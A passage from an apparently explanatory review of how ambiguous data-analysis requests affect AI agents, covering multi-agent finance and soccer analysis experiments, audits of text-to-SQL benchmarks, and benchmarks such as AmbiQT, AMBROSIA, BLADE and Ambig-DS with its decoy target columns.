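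Because the researchers chose the quantity in every run, this experiment is mainly evidence about methods. Like DSBench and MLE-bench, it does not test how analysts choose the quantity.

### Letting AI analysts choose what to measure

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which agents chose what to measure in financial data. The 150 agents, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, analyzed trading from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed over that period. For each hypothesis, the instructions asked the agent to propose its own measure and then estimate that measure's average change per year.

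The table shows the median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the estimates for each hypothesis. The last column gives the single choice that best explained the differences between agents and the share of the variance it explained.

| What changed | Median, % a year | Interquartile range, points | Most influential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | signed or absolute values (17%) |
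| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | logarithms or original units (88%) |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | weighting of trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | logarithms or original units (21%) |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | type of measure (62%) |

Trading volume is the clearest case of different goals. Agents that measured it in dollars found a median increase of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decrease of 4.6%. Both can be true because the price of a share in the fund rose. If 100 shares are traded at $200 each in one year and 70 at $400 in a later year, share volume falls by 30% but dollar volume rises by 40%. Agents that used the same measure hardly disagreed, with an interquartile range of at most 0.25 percentage points in each group.

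The usual measures of statistical uncertainty did not reveal this. All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, including those with opposite signs. A p-value shows how surprising a result would be if the chosen quantity had not changed, but it does not indicate whether the user wanted that quantity.

Disagreement about the quoted spread, the gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers, is closer to a pure difference in method. It came mostly from whether agents took logarithms before fitting a trend. The middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.43 points, and a user who wanted to know whether trading had become cheaper would get the same answer either way.

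Other choices fall between goals and methods. The realised spread is roughly what a dealer earns on a trade after allowing for the price movement that follows. When averaging it, agents could count every trade equally or give larger trades more weight. Gao and Xiao classify this as an analytical choice, not a choice of measure. But an equal-weighted average describes the typical trade, while a volume-weighted one describes the typical share or dollar traded. Someone studying small investors might need the equal-weighted average, and someone studying total trading costs might need the volume-weighted one.

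The same problem arises with market efficiency. Many agents measured it by autocorrelation, which shows how strongly one price change predicts the next and would be zero in a perfectly efficient market. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its signed value rises but its absolute value, the distance from zero, falls. Agents that used absolute values found a median change of +1.6% a year, and those that used signed values found −0.6%. Gao and Xiao describe the difference as purely computational, though only the absolute value always measures distance from efficiency.

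The choice of measure also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 of the 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation, while all 50 running Claude Opus 4.6 chose the variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. A user who asked only one of these models would probably never learn of the other measure.

Gao and Xiao then tried to make the agents' results agree more closely. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Next, the agents read the five highest-rated reports. This reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents whose measures converged, but mostly through imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares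 switched to dollars. The user's needs had not changed between the two rounds, and the researchers found no analytical reason for the swap.

Agreement between agents can be as uninformative as disagreement. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who saw only the Codex results might conclude that the request was clear, the same risk noted earlier for *LHAW*'s agent trials. Shared habits also make AI agents less useful as stand-ins for human analysts. In the finance study that Gao and Xiao took as their model, 58% of the human teams estimated relative changes from one period to the next. None of the 150 agents did, though the wording of their instructions may have led them to fit a trend instead.

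After the pilot, the researchers built a system that carries out a multiverse analysis of a published paper. One agent lists the possible choices and another judges whether each is valid. If an option changes the estimand, the system is supposed to label it as a separate question and leave it out when counting how many analyses support the paper's conclusion. Without such a rule, a multiverse analysis could make a paper about dollar volume appear unreliable because share volume moved in the opposite direction.

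Applying the rule requires a judgement about what the paper was trying to measure. Gao and Xiao's *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) extends the approach to 324 finance papers. Of the 306 that claimed an effect in a particular direction, 16% depended on a single choice, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. The most influential choice was most often the definition of the outcome, which ranked first in 21% of the papers where any choice mattered. The percentages alone don't show how many of those definitions may be alternative measures of the same thing and how many may answer different questions.

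### Choices that a fixed list leaves out

To trace a disagreement to its source, researchers need a record of what each analyst chose. Bertran and colleagues used a predefined list of categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead used language models to extract the choices from the analysts' code. It covered 204 of the soccer analyses from Bertran's experiment, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 by the original human teams.

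The models first identify each decision in a script and the lines of code that carry it out. They then group decisions that do the same thing under different names into options, and group competing options into "forks". Two options compete if a competent analyst could not use both in a single analysis. For example, an analyst can either drop players whose skin tone is unrated or estimate their ratings, so these options belong to the same fork. Removing players with missing data and controlling for age belong to different forks because an analyst can do both.

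This produced 317 forks with 777 options. About 60% of the most common decisions, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses, were missing from the earlier list. A third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran's team recovered from the same runs also did not fit that list. So an account of why analysts disagree can miss common choices if it relies on someone listing them all beforehand.

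Most forks matter little, because few analysts reach them or nearly everyone makes the same choice. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculate an effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of analyses that took a given option, with not reaching the fork counted as an option too. An even split between two options gives 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.2. They call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number is above 1.5. Only 17 of the 317 qualify.

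How an agent calculated standard errors, which determine the width of the confidence interval, was the choice most strongly associated with whether it declared the hypothesis supported. This is a difference in method, since two agents can find the same gap in red cards and disagree only about how certain it is. How an agent handled players with a medium skin tone is harder to classify as a difference in method or goal. Leaving them out compares dark-skinned players with light-skinned ones, while grouping them with either side changes who is being compared. Like the choice of control variables, this can alter the estimand (the quantity being estimated) even though the instructions name it.

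These associations don't establish that a choice caused a result, because Balaji and colleagues didn't assign the choices at random. On analyses not used to fit it, a model based on 36 of the forks predicted about 29% of the variation in the agents' verdicts and only 8% of the variation in the log odds ratio. The number of forks also varied, from roughly 281 to 317, when the researchers repeated the grouping step on identical input, mostly because of forks that few analysts reached.

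The code also contained decisions that the written reports left out, about 7% to 9% of all decisions. That share roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the reports. A user who reads only the report could not object to these choices, whether they affected the method or the question.

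## How existing data-analysis benchmarks treat ambiguous questions

Researchers who find that two analysts answered different questions can report both answers. But a benchmark usually has one reference answer per question, so an agent that correctly answers another reasonable reading gets no credit. The people who wrote the question may not notice the problem, because they had one reading in mind.

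Suppose a benchmark includes the question "How much did our customers spend on average in March?" The company has 100 customers, 80 of whom spent a total of €2,400 that month. The average is €24 over all customers and €30 over those who made a purchase. If the reference answer is €30, an agent that returns €24 fails, even though its code works and its interpretation is sensible.

### What a single accepted answer does to a score

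A benchmark might have 100 tasks, of which 70 are clear and 30 have two equally good readings. If the scoring program accepts only one reading of each ambiguous task, an agent that never makes a technical mistake will get all 70 clear tasks right but will have to guess which reading the author intended on the other 30. It would get about 15 of those right and score about 85. Someone who saw only the score would think the agent had failed about 15 tasks, when it had solved every one of them under a reasonable reading.

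Luck alone would put this agent anywhere from 80 to 90 about 95% of the time. A longer benchmark would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of habit. An agent that tends to read questions as the author does will keep its advantage however many tasks there are:

expected score = e × (70 + 30 × g)

Here e is the share of tasks the agent carries out correctly, and g is the share of ambiguous tasks on which it picks the author's reading. The formula assumes that the agent is equally reliable on clear and ambiguous tasks.

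| Agent | Carries out tasks correctly (e) | Picks the author's reading (g) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 50% | 85.0 |
| Q | 90% | 90% | 87.3 |
| R | 100% | 0%, because it asks instead | 70.0 |

Agent Q gets a tenth of its work wrong and still ranks above P, but only while it chooses the author's interpretation on more than about 81% of the ambiguous tasks. If the two agents matched the author equally often, P would rank higher. Agent R asks questions, as many users would want, but it ranks last because the benchmark has nobody to answer them.

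Guessing what a question's author meant can be useful if most users would mean the same thing. When the readings are equally good, a high g reflects familiarity with the benchmark authors' habits, which doesn't help a manager whose habits are different.

### How common accidental ambiguity is

Gomm and colleagues, who consider it sensible for users to leave some choices to the system, looked for ambiguous questions in 15 datasets. Ten contain questions about tables. Two, Spider and BIRD, test text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into SQL database queries. The other three, DA-Code, DA-Eval and KramaBench, contain data-analysis tasks.

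They sampled up to 500 questions from each dataset and used GPT-5 to check whether each question made five things clear: the entities to analyze, the period, the place or other context, the goal of the analysis and the method. A question counted as unambiguous only if all five were clear. The instructions allowed sensible defaults, such as the latest figures for a question about a country's population.

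Only a small fraction of the questions in the 15 datasets were unambiguous, and the share was particularly low in DA-Eval and DA-Code. Most of the datasets nevertheless expect a single answer.

A data-science expert validated the model's labels by reviewing and correcting them for 148 questions. The original and corrected verdicts on ambiguity agreed in 95% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.866. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In early trials, annotators often disagreed only because their background knowledge differed, so Gomm and colleagues chose this review method. But a reviewer who sees the model's label first may accept a doubtful one, so the agreement figures probably overstate the model's accuracy.

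The standard used to label the questions matters more for data-science agents. Gomm and colleagues assumed a system that must first find the right table in a huge collection. Under their instructions, a question that gets its period or context from the words "in the dataset" counts as ambiguous, because such a system doesn't know which dataset the user means, though an agent that already has the file would. They also report that many of the questions specified the method adequately but not the scope of the data, which a file can supply. The audit is therefore good evidence about searching open collections, but it overstates how often an agent with a file would face an ambiguous task.

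The same audit looked for questions that rely on knowledge of the data, such as a column heading, an internal order number or the exact price of someone's pizza. Such questions were common, especially in the datasets for complex analysis. Two experts who independently labelled 145 questions agreed only moderately on which ones relied on this knowledge, with a kappa of 0.53. Labels from the model, GPT-5 mini, matched each expert's somewhat better, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.60.

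*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for open-ended analysis, gives an example from earlier benchmarks of a question that uses the dataset's own column names: calculate the mean and standard deviation of the "Mar.2019" column. The target is clear. But a manager who has never opened the file would ask about sales in March, and the agent would have to find out whether that meant orders, revenue or revenue after refunds. Borrowed column names can therefore make some benchmark questions clearer than real requests, though others in the same benchmark are less clear because they leave out details. A user who built the spreadsheet might well use its column names, so these questions are unrealistic only for some users.

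Text-to-SQL systems always work with a known database, so they don't have to identify the dataset. Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two text-to-SQL benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent tested each reference query against the database and flagged suspected errors. Two members of the four-person team independently checked every flagged case, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The team then searched for similar errors in other questions about the same databases.

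| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 498 | 121 |
| Questions with any error | 263 (53%) | 76 (63%) |
| Questions with an ambiguity | 78 (16%) | 18 (15%) |

One BIRD question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", but two tables in the database have a diagnosis column. Another asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, without specifying the year or whether to return the driver's name or ID number. Seven Spider questions are ambiguous about the output format. An agent passes only if it removes quotation marks from the results, but the questions don't mention this requirement.

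Ambiguity was less common than plain mistakes in the reference queries. Most often, annotators had misunderstood the database, which affected 152 of the BIRD questions. Such mistakes also lower a capable agent's score, but correcting the query fixes them, whereas fixing an ambiguous question requires rewording it or accepting more answers.

Counts like these depend heavily on how ambiguity is defined. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, cite one study that found up to 87% of queries to a Stack Exchange database underspecified, and another in which 11% of queries had ambiguous column names. Jin and Zhu's audit covers only text-to-SQL, so its figure of 15% to 16% is not an estimate for benchmarks in which agents build predictive models.

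Jin and Zhu then tested how much errors in a benchmark affect its rankings. They reviewed 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on both versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh. Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32.

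The experiment doesn't show how much of this reshuffle ambiguity caused, because the corrections covered every type of error. Nineteen questions needed new wording and 41 needed a new reference query, with some needing both. One agent, SFT CodeS-15B, was a real counterpart to agent Q. It had earned credit on two questions by counting repeated entries more than once, the same mistake the annotators had made, and it lost that credit after the correction.

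Gomm and colleagues recommend labelling the questions in existing datasets by type and reporting results separately for each. In the example of 100 tasks, agent P would then score 100% on the 70 clear ones, and readers would not mistake its guesses on the other 30 for technical errors.

### Accepting several answers to a database question

Benchmark authors can also accept every reasonable answer. Bhaskar and colleagues did this in AmbiQT, a benchmark of more than 3,000 questions. They took questions from Spider and altered the databases so that each question fits two SQL queries, both of which are accepted. For instance, a request for the names of high-school students could refer to a column of full names or one of given names.

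The system under test returns its five best queries, and a program compares their results with those of the accepted queries. Bhaskar and colleagues report how often at least one of the two accepted answers appears among the five and how often both do. On questions with two possible columns, ChatGPT found at least one answer 53% of the time and both 23% of the time. On questions where it was unclear whether the answer required combining two tables, RESDSQL, then a leading text-to-SQL system, found at least one answer 69% of the time and never found both. These are 2023 systems, but the gap between finding one answer and finding both shows how much a test with one accepted answer can miss.

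This scoring doesn't penalize the other queries among the five, so a system can earn full credit by offering many guesses. AmbiQT's databases are also somewhat artificial. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, object that AmbiQT creates some ambiguities by copying a table under a new name. If both copies hold the same rows, the user gets the same answer from either. Some queries also return nothing, and a program that compares results can't distinguish one empty answer from another. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) excludes questions with such queries from its experiments, which reduces AmbiQT's test set from about 3,000 questions to 1,800.

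For AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata generated 846 databases with a language model and checked them by hand. Human annotators wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions, along with a plain-language version of each interpretation. One question asks for "$150 wellness programs and day spas". The answer is two places if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs.

In Saparina and Lapata's benchmark, each question has two or three accepted queries. The queries were generated from templates for some types of ambiguity, and annotators wrote the original queries for others. Saparina and Lapata then ran the queries to confirm that each returned a result and that no two queries for the same question returned the same one. A reading is therefore accepted only if it changes the answer, which is close to the decision-relevance condition that Stoisser and colleagues apply to prediction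 tasks.

AMBROSIA has three main measures. Recall is the share of accepted answers that the system finds, and precision is the share of the system's answers that are accepted. AllFound is the share of questions for which the system finds every accepted answer. In the spa example, a system that returned the list of two places and one wrong list would have 50% recall and 50% precision, and the question would not count towards AllFound.

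In 2024, Llama 3 70B had the highest recall on ambiguous questions, but that was only 31%, even though its instructions mentioned that questions might be ambiguous. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the questions. When it found an accepted answer, its choice of reading was far from random. For questions like the spa example, it applied the condition to both items 98% of the time. On a benchmark that accepts only one answer, such a model would do very well or very badly on these questions, depending on which reading the author intended.

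Newer systems do better, though the figures are hard to compare. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an AllFound score of 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple instruction to give several readings, and 82% for IntentRL, a model trained on AMBROSIA. The test set contains 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous questions, so a system that got every unambiguous question right but missed at least one reading of every ambiguous question would score 70%.

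An answer outside the accepted set lowers precision, whether it is a mistake or a reasonable reading that the annotators overlooked. Yin and colleagues found that on 76% of questions, IntentRL, which always returns five queries, gave more answers than the benchmark accepts. Their own system, AIR, did so on 33%. Many of these extra answers are probably mistakes, since most of the questions have only one accepted reading. But the scores alone don't show which are mistakes and which are reasonable alternatives, such as Gemini 3 Flash's addition of the two columns in the bicycle task.

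The set's boundaries also depend on how ambiguity is defined. Saparina and Lapata exclude uncertainty about the form of the output, such as whether to include extra columns. A benchmark built on their definition would therefore not test whether an agent notices when a task leaves unclear whether to submit labels or probabilities.

### Accepting several choices in an open-ended analysis

BLADE, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, contains 12 research questions with datasets, including one about soccer referees and red cards. For each question, an agent must choose the variables, prepare the data and specify a statistical model. These steps involve too many choices for anyone to list every acceptable result, so BLADE scores individual decisions.

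To create the accepted set, 11 experts recorded the decisions they made in independent analyses. GPT-4 generated further options, and the experts judged these and one another's decisions. They agreed on 75% to 80% of the decisions from fellow experts and only 13% to 27% of those from GPT-4. After they discussed the disputed cases and dropped many of the GPT-4 options, 536 accepted decisions remained.

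Agents can express the same decision in different ways, so GPT-4o judges whether two descriptions of a variable mean the same thing. It also breaks the agent's data-preparation code into steps, which a program compares with the experts' steps. The agent gets credit if it produces the same column of values or follows roughly the same steps. Two of the researchers checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found 92% to 97% correct, depending on the task.

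BLADE measures precision as the average share of an agent's decisions that match the accepted set. Coverage is the share of the accepted set that ten runs of the agent find between them. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

An agent with 60% precision and 20% coverage would score 30%. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, scored 45%. Coverage was lowest for statistical models, where no system found more than 13% of the accepted options.

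An agent that made the same defensible choices in every run would score poorly on coverage, but it would still give a sound analysis to a user who asked once. Coverage matters more to a user who wants to know which other analyses would have been reasonable.

The accepted set can also mix differences in goal with differences in method, as with the choice of control variables in the soccer data. Gu and colleagues mostly match decisions one at a time, so an agent could earn credit for combining choices that make sense only under different readings of the question.

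A defensible decision counts as a miss if none of the experts accepted it. Gomm and colleagues argue that the predefined solutions in BLADE and KramaBench don't cover all reasonable choices. The problem could be substantial, because Balaji and colleagues found many common decisions in AI analysts' code that an earlier list had left out.

Accepting several answers is harder when the task is to build a predictive model. A text-to-SQL system can easily return three queries, but an agent that is unsure of the target would have to build a separate model for each interpretation, and a Kaggle-style task accepts only one submission file. A benchmark can instead keep one correct answer and let the system ask for the missing detail. *ODUTQA-MDC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated user for questions about tables.

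## How a clear task is turned into an ambiguous one

*Ambig-DS*, which Stoisser and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk published in May 2026, also accepts one answer per task, but presents each task in two versions. The first is the original contest task, which states the target and the metric, and the second leaves one of them out. An agent works on each version separately, and the same program scores both submissions against the same hidden outcomes.

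Each ambiguous task is paired with a clear version of the same prediction problem, which shows what the agent can do when it knows the goal. Without this pairing, a low score on ambiguous tasks would be hard to interpret. An agent might average 0.6 on fifty clear tasks and 0.4 on fifty ambiguous ones only because the ambiguous set contained harder prediction problems.

Stoisser and colleagues keep the original scoring program, so stricter marking can't explain lower scores on the ambiguous version. Chan and colleagues wrote MLE-bench's scoring code for each contest from the metric in its description. For the cactus photographs, that code still computes ROC-AUC after Stoisser and colleagues delete the metric from the prompt. An agent that submits hard labels therefore loses the same amount whether or not the prompt names the metric.

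For the MLE-bench tasks, Stoisser and colleagues compare each score with the median human contestant's instead of using the benchmark's medal count. The medal count would hide many drops in performance, because an agent too weak to win a medal on the clear version can't do worse by that measure on the ambiguous one. For the DSBench tasks, they keep the relative performance gap. *DSBench* sets negative values to zero, so a model slightly worse than the baseline scores the same as a useless one.

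Because the outcomes and scoring are the same across versions, a consistent drop in scores must come from the edits to the prompt and data. Attributing the drop to the missing target or metric also assumes that the edits changed nothing else important. This assumption is safer for the metric tasks than for the target tasks.

### Building a false target

Stoisser and colleagues made target tasks from 51 of DSBench's 74 modelling tasks. In 33 of them the agent sorts cases into categories, and in 18 it predicts a number. The edited training file has two columns with uninformative names, val_1 and val_2. One is the real target, renamed, and the other is a decoy that the researchers computed to resemble it.

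The decoy column has to be learnable from the features but unrelated to the real target. A shuffled copy of the real target would have the right values, but no model could predict it from the features, and an agent would soon notice. A model trained on a copy with small errors would also predict the real target well, so the score would barely drop.

The researchers build it by a method called rank-mapping:

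1. Find the features with the weakest rank correlation with the real target. They use roughly the weakest 70%, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 40.
2. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all of them count equally.
3. Add up the standardised values in each row to get one score per row.
4. Give the row with the lowest score the smallest value in the real target column, the next row the second smallest, and so on.

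The table works through this for five invented hours of bicycle rentals, using only two features.

| Hour | Real rentals | Wind, km/h | Humidity, % | Score | Decoy rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 50 | 0.71 | 210 |
| 2 | 210 | 15 | 40 | −1.41 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 80 | 0.00 | 150 |
| 4 | 300 | 20 | 70 | 1.41 | 300 |
| 5 | 150 | 10 | 60 | −0.71 | 90 |

Hour 1 has a standardised wind speed of 1.41 and a standardised humidity of −0.71, which add up to about 0.71. That is the second-highest score, so hour 1 receives the second-highest number of rentals, 210. The decoy column contains the same five numbers as the real one, so their average and range are identical. But the Spearman correlation between them is zero, so an agent that predicted the decoy perfectly would learn nothing about which hours were really busy.

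With a yes-or-no target, the method gives "yes" to the highest-scoring rows, as many as there are in the real column.

So far, the decoy follows from the features by a simple rule, and a good model could learn it almost perfectly. Most real targets are harder to predict, so the researchers add noise. For a numerical target, they add random amounts to the decoy values and repeat the ranking. If the noise lowers hour 1 from 210 to 160 and raises hour 3 from 150 to 170, hour 3 ranks higher and gets the 210, while hour 1 gets the 150. The column still contains the same five numbers. For a categorical target, they swap labels between random pairs of rows.

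They choose the amount of noise by comparing how well a standard method based on decision trees predicts each of the two columns. They use three-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into three parts and tests the method on each part after training it on the other two. The score is ROC-AUC for columns with two categories, accuracy for columns with more than two, and R², the share of the variation a model explains, for columns of numbers. They adjust the noise until the two scores are as close as possible, ideally within 0.02.

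### The bicycle files before and after

In the bicycle task, the edits change nearly every heading.

| File | Original version | Ambiguous version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | datetime, season, holiday, workingday, weather, temp, atemp, humidity, windspeed, casual, registered, count | datetime, f_01 to f_08, val_1, val_2 |
| Test data | datetime, season, holiday, workingday, weather, temp, atemp, humidity, windspeed | datetime, f_01 to f_08 |
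| Sample submission | datetime, count | datetime, prediction |

The real target, count, is renamed val_1. The original names of the eight features are also removed so that an agent can't use them to identify the decoy. With those names, an agent could find that one candidate depends on temperature in a sensible way and the other on an odd mixture of weak influences.

The edited file no longer has the columns for casual and registered users. They add up to the total, so an agent could have used them to identify the real target with one line of code. But a person asking about demand might also have meant one of those columns. The researchers' notes on the task still list rentals by one type of user as a plausible reading, even though the columns are gone.

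The language model Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the prompts, with instructions to make the smallest edits that would hide the target. In the bicycle prompt, it changed "predicted count" to "predicted value" and removed the descriptions of the three rental columns, but kept the metric. It was also told not to mention val_1 or val_2, so the prompt looks like an ordinary request with one target, and the agent discovers the second candidate only when it opens the file.

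When the agent submits its predictions, the scoring program matches them to the original format and compares them with the hidden hourly totals. A model trained on val_2 can run without errors and do well in the agent's own cross-validation but still score badly on the hidden totals.

### Removing the metric

The metric tasks, which come from 61 of MLE-bench's 75 contests, needed no false data. The agent sees the same files in both versions, and only the prompt differs. In the cactus task, the original prompt specified both the metric and the form of output in one sentence, which defined the score as the area under the ROC curve "between the predicted probability and the observed target". The edit replaced that sentence.

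The rest of the prompt stays, including what to predict and the columns the agent's file needs, "id" and "has_cactus". The "has_cactus" column could hold either a hard label such as 1 or a probability such as 0.8. In other contests, Opus also had to delete formulas, statements of whether higher or lower scores are better, and hints about cut-offs or rankings.

Removing only the description of the metric is a cleaner experiment than the target suite, since the agent keeps all the data. But the difficulty of the ambiguous version depends on how well the agent's usual choice fits the missing metric. An agent that always submits probabilities will produce the right kind of output for ROC-AUC and for log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities. It could do well on those tasks without noticing that anything was missing, but would run into trouble on tasks scored by accuracy.

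### Which edited tasks the researchers kept

Every edited task had to meet the four conditions for admissible ambiguity. The instructions to the checking model also list the clues to the hidden framing that disqualify a task. A target prompt fails if it names the original target, uses a synonym such as "rentals per hour", keeps an original feature name, or signals that there are two candidates. A metric prompt fails if it contains part of a formula or asks for a probability in a way that identifies the metric.

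Stoisser and colleagues rejected 23 of the DSBench tasks, commonly because the original had several targets or an unclear one, clues to the target remained after the edit, or the edit was invalid. Excluding tasks with unclear targets makes sense in a paired design, which needs one unambiguous version, but it also removes some of the tasks that most resemble untidy real requests.

Fourteen MLE-bench tasks were rejected. Some needed too much compute to run. In others, the metric was still obvious from the task or the submission format, or the alternative metrics would not have changed the agent's work.

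The next table shows how often three language models, applying the checks separately, agreed with the final decision after human review.

| Check | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable framings | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| No clue to the hidden framing | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| The choice would change the work | 79% | 71% | 80% |
| The rest of the task is intact | 80% | 79% | 79% |
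| Overall decision to keep or reject | 85% | 80% | 81% |

Opus has the highest overall agreement with the final decisions, but it also helped with the original verification, so its judgement may have influenced the human reviewer's. The other two models give a better idea of how an outsider would judge the tasks. They agreed with the final decision on 80% and 81% of tasks.

### Whether a solver can find the real target

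The target tasks can be checked more directly, because the researchers know which column is real and can measure how well they disguised it. The two columns contain exactly the same values in all 51 tasks. The median absolute Spearman correlation between them is 0.018, and in nine out of ten tasks it is at most about 0.16. The highest is 0.46, so in at least one task a model trained on the wrong column would still learn something about the right one.

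Matching the columns' predictability was harder. The gap between their cross-validation scores is within the intended 0.02 in 29 tasks, within 0.05 in 40 and within 0.10 in 44. Stoisser and colleagues kept the other seven tasks rather than shrink the suite. The largest gap in their list of released tasks, about 0.30, is in the bicycle task, their example of target ambiguity. The features explain 34% of the variation in the real rentals and 64% in the decoy, so an agent that took the more predictable column for the target would choose wrongly.

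Even a small gap can help an agent identify the decoy. In a Kaggle practice contest from January 2021, the features explain 4% of the variation in the real target and none of the variation in the decoy. The gap is below 0.05, but with 240,000 training rows, even a weak pattern is easy to distinguish from none, so an agent could reasonably suspect that the column with no pattern is the decoy.

Such clues largely cancel out across the suite. The decoy is more predictable than the real target in 26 tasks, and the real target is more predictable in 25. The table lists the six methods Stoisser and colleagues used to try to pick the real target. It also includes a simple rule for comparison, whose result can be worked out from the released task list.

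| Method | Real target chosen |
|---|---|
| Compare the entropy of the columns, a measure of how varied their values are | 58.8% |
| Choose the column that is easier to predict, using a basic tree model | 49.0% |
| Choose the column that is easier to predict, using a stronger tree model | 51.0% |
| Ask Claude Opus 4.7, with the original task prompt | 62.7% |
| Ask Claude Opus 4.7, with only the column names and data | 54.9% |
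| Ask Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to apply their knowledge of the subject | 56.9% |
| Always choose val_1 | 60.8% |

The entropy method should not be able to distinguish the columns, because they contain the same values, so its 58.8% presumably reflects how it breaks ties. Always choosing val_1 does almost as well as the best method, because val_1 is the real target in 31 of the 51 tasks. If the researchers assigned the names at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in six, so it doesn't suggest a mistake. But an agent that habitually trains on the first candidate column would get the target right 61% of the time without understanding the task, so 61% is a fairer baseline than 50% for judging an agent that rarely picks val_2.

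An average near 50% doesn't prove that every task is ambiguous. Gemini and GPT-5.4 together chose correctly in 29 of 51 tasks. They would get the same result if they recognised the real target with certainty in 7 tasks and guessed in the other 44, getting half of them right.

The bicycle task could be one of those where an agent can tell the real column from the decoy. Its ambiguous version still includes each row's date and time, though not as one of the eight features, so an agent could plot both columns by hour of the day. Real rentals should rise when people commute, while the decoy should not follow that pattern unless the weather happens to. Stoisser and colleagues' test of subject knowledge included patterns over time, so it should have picked up some such clues, but they report only the average for the whole suite.

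### Artificial columns and real requests

The edits that hide the target also remove the feature names. In the original bicycle task, an agent can see which column marks working days and use it to build better features. In the ambiguous version, it sees only f_01 to f_08. Part of any drop in score could therefore come from the missing names, even if the agent picks the right target column. To avoid this problem, a comparison could give agents the same anonymous files with and without identifying the target. Stoisser and colleagues come close to this with a third condition, in which the agent can ask one question about the ambiguous version before starting work.

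The missing names also make the ambiguity unlike the kind found in a company's records. The manager's data would have headings for cancellations and use of the service, and an agent could ask whether the list was for forecasting revenue or winning people back. When the columns are called val_1 and val_2, the agent can ask little more than which one to predict. In some ways the artificial ambiguity is easier to notice, because an agent that sorted both columns would find the same values in each, which almost never happens with two real measurements. It is hard to say whether agents would notice more or fewer ambiguities in a real company's files.

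A decoy is also a strange alternative because nobody could want predictions of it, whereas a manager can have a use for either list of lost customers. It still counts as admissible under the definition of an ambiguous task, since the agent has no good grounds for ruling it out. Real alternatives also tend to be related to each other. For example, rentals by registered users are part of total rentals, so a model trained on them would probably still predict the total fairly well. The researchers designed the decoy to be nearly unrelated to the real target, so a wrong choice is easy to detect and sharply reduces performance. The size of that drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much a typical misunderstanding would harm a user.

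Memory is a greater concern for the metric tasks. The contests are public, so a language model may have been trained on text about them. MLE-bench forbids agents from filling in predictions from memory. It also compares each agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the contest and disqualifies any attempt that is more than 60% similar. These measures target recalled answers and copied code, so they would not catch an agent that remembered how a contest was scored.

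The edited prompts make this kind of recall easy because the checking model had instructions to make sure that each contest's background, timeline, prizes and citation were still in place. An agent that recognised the cactus contest could remember that the metric was ROC-AUC and submit probabilities. It would appear to cope well with the missing metric only because it already knew what the metric was, so the harm from ambiguity would look smaller than it is.

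Recall of the public contest is less reliable in the target suite because the published column names no longer match the files. Gemini 3 Flash took val_1 and val_2 for casual and registered rentals, although neither term appeared in the files or in the edited prompt's description of the data. The model most likely remembered the terms from the contest, which led it to the wrong target.

Opus proposed the task edits and helped check them, and a smaller Claude model was among the agents tested. GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which come from other companies, accepted most of the same tasks, but this doesn't show that they would have written similar ones. Opus's habits can have only a limited effect on the target suite, because a formula produces the decoy and many of the prompt edits replace one word with another. The metric suite depends more on Opus's wording, since the only change is the new description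 of the scoring.

Each kind of ambiguity comes from a different benchmark. The target tasks all use tables, while MLE-bench also includes images, text and recorded signals, and the two suites have different scoring scales. If agents lost more points on the target tasks, the cause could be the missing target, the type of data or the scale. Stoisser and colleagues therefore analyze the suites separately and do not compare how much scores drop in each.

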